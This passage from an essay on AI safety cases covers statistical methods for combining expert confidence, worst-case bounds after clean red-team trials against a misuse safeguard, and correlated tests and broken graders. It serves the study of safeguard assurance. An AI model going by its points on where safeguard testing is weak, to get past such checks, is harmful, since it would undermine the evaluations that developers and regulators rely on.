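The best argument for doing this arithmetic throughout a safety case is that decisions depend on such quantities even when nobody writes them down. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood "fair chance" differently. They also cite an example against their own position, the Challenger disaster, where managers trusted numerical estimates over the engineers' doubts before the launch.

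Bloomfield and Rushby have changed their minds about how to combine the numbers. They no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as a general method, because both give very low totals and take little account of how the argument works. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the supporting claims relate to one another. They apply the formulas to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

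| How the three claims relate | Formula | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each step builds on the one before | Multiply, with each confidence assuming the earlier steps succeeded | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risks | Average | 85% |
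| All support the same conclusion and overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| All support the same conclusion, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

(For the 76%, they assume that the second and third claims rise to 89% and 95% once the earlier steps have succeeded.)

The same three opinions about the claims lead to a doubt about the conclusion of anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, depending on how the claims relate. How they relate is also a matter of judgement, and it can matter far more than the percentages.

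Bloomfield and Rushby also revisit the seven-day deadline for taking a model offline. They argue that Barrett and colleagues defined detection, revision and removal as successive steps, so each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. If so, multiplying 48%, 81% and 56% to get about 22% is exactly right and doesn't require assuming independence.

Some calculations of combined confidence still give odd results. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The example then multiplies this by 90%, the confidence that they are independent, and gets 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. But even if the two methods overlap, the 95% from testing still holds. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

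They still use such totals mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile, and only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound.

### Ranking the doubts

This is close to using the numbers only for ranking. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from SRI, the research institute where Rushby works, states that probabilistic doubt helps assessors keep track of the weak and strong parts of an argument but is not for overall decisions. Barrett and colleagues would similarly rank defeaters by how likely each is to hold, how much it would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

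Ranking doubts requires less accuracy than deciding whether to deploy, because the order doesn't change if an expert understates every doubt by a factor of five. Suppose a 5% doubt would take ten days to resolve and a 2% doubt would take one day. The developer should start with the 2% doubt, because resolving it removes two percentage points per day instead of half a point.

But experts are more wrong about some things than others. The Siemens staff estimated the repair time for coding defects almost exactly but overestimated it for analysis defects by 66%. If the expert understates only the ten-day doubt by a factor of five, its true value is 25%. Resolving it then removes 2.5 points per day, so the order is wrong.

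A ranking also doesn't show the developer when to stop resolving doubts. Once the worst are resolved, somebody still has to decide whether the rest are small enough to release the model, which requires either a number or a judgement in place of one.

### Worst cases and 300 clean trials

Assessors who doubt a claim can make a weaker one instead, but in the worst case this is rarely enough to offset the doubt without test evidence. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out how much failure-free test results help.

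Before any tests, the worst-case bound x + y − xy gives 5.1% for the safeguard, because it assumes that every misuse attempt succeeds if the expert is wrong. In this example, only 10% of attempts succeeded without the safeguard, so as long as the safeguard can't make misuse easier, the worst case is the 0.6% calculated above.

Suppose the developer makes 300 realistic attempts to get past the safeguard and none succeeds. If the safeguard had no effect, the chance of this would be 0.9^300, or about two in 100 trillion. But this result doesn't rule out a smaller error in the expert's estimate, because a safeguard that cut the success rate to 0.5% would still stop all 300 attempts about 22% of the time.

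Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst case puts the whole doubt, x, on a single failure rate z. This rate is high enough to do harm and low enough to have a reasonable chance of surviving the tests. It also puts the rest of the expert's belief exactly at the claimed limit, y. After n clean trials, the expected rate is

[(1 − x)(1 − y)^n × y + x(1 − z)^n × z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − z)^n]

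and the assessor chooses the z that makes this largest. For the safeguard, x is 0.05, y is 0.001 and n is 300. The worst z is about 0.44%, which gives an expected success rate of 0.106% and a 94-fold gain. If the expert deserves only 80% confidence, the result is 0.128%, a 78-fold gain.

The trials have therefore removed most of the effect of the expert's overconfidence. The difference between 95% and 80% changed the expected rate by a factor of 3.5 before the trials, but by only about a fifth afterwards. The result still depends on the expert having some credibility, because by the 3/p rule, 300 clean trials on their own show only that the rate is below about 1%, a tenfold gain.

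This worst case never falls below 0.1%, however many clean trials the developer adds, because the expert said nothing about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues suggest also asking the expert how likely it is that the system can't fail at all. In one of their examples, an expert is 95% confident that the failure probability is below one in 2,000. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is about one in 1,900. If the expert had also put a 50% chance on the software being free of faults, the worst case would be about one in 5,300. They think experts could judge the chance of having no faults more comfortably than a tiny failure rate, at least for simple software that somebody has tried to prove correct. That judgment would be harder to defend for a safeguard that people keep finding new ways around.

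Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a bound cautious about one claim may not be cautious about another. The 300 trials greatly reduce the expected success rate, but the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% stays at 95%, because the remaining 5% of probability might all be on a rate of 0.11%, which 300 trials can't distinguish from 0.1%. For the weaker claim that the rate is at most 1%, the guaranteed confidence rises from 95% to 99.7%. The developer therefore has to choose the claim before doing the calculation.

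If even one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the expert's single percentage would no longer guarantee anything under Salako and Muhammad's solution for records that contain failures. The expert might have meant 95% confidence that misuse never succeeds. One success would refute that belief and leave only the 5% doubt, so the worst case would go back to 10%.

Asking the expert for more detail beforehand reduces this problem. Suppose the expert had divided the 95% into 45% for a rate below 0.01% and 50% for a rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. After one success in 300 attempts, the worst case would be about 0.35%. But the developer must then rely on a second elicited percentage, which concerns even rarer events.

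### When the trials are not independent

The 300 attempts might not be separate pieces of evidence, as assumed so far. They might be rewordings of a few attacks, they might all be easier than real attacks, or the grading program might fail to detect harmful answers. In each case, the trials tend to give the same result for the same reason.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two quantities, the failure rate p and the chance λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals p, the trials are independent. If λ is 1, every trial has the same result as the first. The chance of no failures is then 1 − p for any number of trials, so 300 trials without a failure are no more evidence about p than one.

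The table gives the worst-case success rate for the safeguard, with the gain in brackets. The row for ten trials is a rough approximation for 300 attempts that use only ten different methods.

| What the 300 clean trials are worth | Expert's claim deserves 95% | Expert's claim deserves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60% (17-fold) | 2.1% (5-fold) |
| One trial | 0.55% (18-fold) | 1.9% (5-fold) |
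| Ten independent trials | 0.28% (36-fold) | 0.90% (11-fold) |
| 300 independent trials | 0.11% (94-fold) | 0.13% (78-fold) |

When the trials are worth little, the expert's calibration matters a great deal again.

An assessor usually doesn't know how strongly the tests depend on one another. Salako and Zhao analysed this case for a protection system that should fail on at most one demand in 10,000. They considered three assessors who were initially 60% to 83% confident that the system met this target, and who each had a 5% suspicion that failures cluster together. As the system passed more tests without failing, the assessors' worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. Their confidence would have kept rising towards 100% if they had been certain that the tests were independent.

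A simplified version of the safeguard example shows why. Suppose the assessor gives a 95% chance that the safeguard works, meaning that each trial is independent and has exactly a 0.1% chance of a successful attack. The assessor gives the other 5% to the safeguard having no effect, which includes a 0.5% chance that it has no effect and all trials give the same result.

| Clean trials | Confidence that the safeguard works |
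|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.5% |
| 300 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% |
| 3,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

If the success rate is 0.1%, about ten of 10,000 attempts should succeed, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000. A useless safeguard with a broken grader would produce zero successes 90% of the time, so zero successes is evidence that something is wrong with the test.

My simplified example rules out a failure rate below 0.1%, though most people would respond that the safeguard must be better than that. Salako and Zhao's assessors allowed for lower failure rates, and their worst-case confidence still fell. Their preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults. A developer with 300 clean trials needn't worry about the decline, but one with many thousands should check the grader before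 running more.

One way to check it is to include attacks that ought to succeed. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a clean record sometimes gives less confidence than one with a few failures. In the safeguard example, one successful attack followed by hundreds of unsuccessful ones would rule out the suspicion that every trial gives the same result. But they also found that each additional failure usually requires much more testing to support the same claim, and that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system.

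### Leaving the numbers out

All these calculations assume that it makes sense to put an expert's percentage into a formula. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for doing so in safety cases. For nine, they found examples with implausible results, usually by slightly changing the inventors' examples. For two others, they had no example they could reproduce, and for the last, they could not adapt the example.

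In one case, an argument that a system was safe depended on having a complete list of hazards. Lowering confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system only from 90% to 86%. In another case, a system had 21 hazards, with good evidence for 20 of them and very poor evidence for the other. The method scored the argument at 0.77 out of 1 and accepted it. Describing 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard reduced the score to 0.08, though the system and evidence were unchanged.

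Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach such calculations, because an assessor would already have rejected an argument with a claim that weak. This answers the extreme examples, but not the more basic objection that nobody has shown the numbers to be trustworthy. Only two of the twelve methods had been evaluated with people, one in an experiment with 31 students and the other in a survey of 21 safety experts.

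Graydon and Holloway suggest better ways to test a method. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results, and different acceptable arguments about the same system should also give similar results. Systems to which the method assigns higher confidence should have fewer accidents. They think that until a method passes such tests, its numbers could be worse than words, because readers will trust the numbers more.

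Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, similarly argue that estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction requires either a set of similar past events or a reliable theory, and that we have neither. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

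They also doubt that a track record could show whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under a logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of the questions. A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer forecasts, but somebody would first have to find enough rare events with known outcomes.

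This objection is much weaker for the safeguard than for extinction, because developers can make thousands of misuse attempts and count the successes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of measurable AI milestones, and they accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions. They are concerned about governments, which have to justify burdensome restrictions to people who disagree. A regulator who approves or blocks a model because of an expert's 95% would have to justify that decision in the same way.

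The better response to these critics is to treat the expert's number as a prediction that testing can refute, and to leave it out of the top claim until it has been tested. Removing the number would leave the judgement in place but express it in words such as "very likely", which readers interpret differently.

### What to record, and how much to discount

The example suggests some practical rules, all of which cost something.

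The safety case should state what quantity the expert estimated and what result would count against the estimate. "Cuts successful misuse to 0.1%" could refer to amateurs or skilled attackers, and to single attempts or people who keep trying. For a testable version, the expert could predict that at most three of 1,000 new attempts by a named outside team will succeed. The chance of four or more successes is about 2% if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 99% if it is 1%. This test requires 1,000 attempts, and a claim this specific does not cover attackers unlike the outside team.

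The safety case should also record who gave the number, what they had read, whether they answered alone, how the question was worded and whether they would benefit from a favourable answer. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasters should explain their process and evidence. Attaching names to estimates could make employees less willing to express doubts about their company's product, so an outside reviewer might hold the names and publish only the roles.

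If several experts answered, the case should show all their answers. Suppose five experts give the safeguard 99%, 95%, 95%, 90% and 60%. The median is 95%, which hides the 60% answer, and the average is about 88%. If we assume for simplicity that the safeguard has no effect when the claim is wrong, the most optimistic expert's answer implies a success rate of 0.2% and the most pessimistic expert's implies 4.1%. Publishing that range makes the decision harder to defend, whichever way it goes, but it also gives the developer a reason to find out what the most pessimistic expert knows before paying for more tests.

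Discounting the 95% to 80% requires a record of the expert's earlier claims. Twenty claims would be enough to detect overconfidence of this size, since a calibrated expert would get 16 or fewer right only about 1.6% of the time, but not enough to measure it precisely. Sixteen right out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from 56% to 94%, which implies a gain between about twofold and 15-fold. Somebody also has to write the twenty questions and find the answers, and the expert's skill may not carry over to a new kind of safeguard. An organisation without a record should show the result for several discounts, as the table above does for two.

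Developers should report the number of different attack methods as well as the number of attempts. If 300 attempts use ten methods, the developer can calculate the gain from each count and report that it lies between 36-fold and 94-fold, or between 11-fold and 78-fold if the expert's percentage should be only 80%. Inventing new methods takes longer than rewording old attacks. A developer could still be too generous in judging whether two attacks are really different, so it would be better for outsiders to group them.

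Finally, the numbers have to change after an incident. If somebody gets past the safeguard in real use and the developer repairs it, the 300 clean trials tested only the old version. The cautious course is to return to the 17-fold or fivefold gain until the new version has passed its own trials, and to count the failed claim in the expert's record. Repeating the trials is expensive, and the rule gives developers a reason to avoid looking for incidents or to call them something else. A regulator could weaken that incentive by requiring developers to report incidents and having somebody outside the company decide which ones count.
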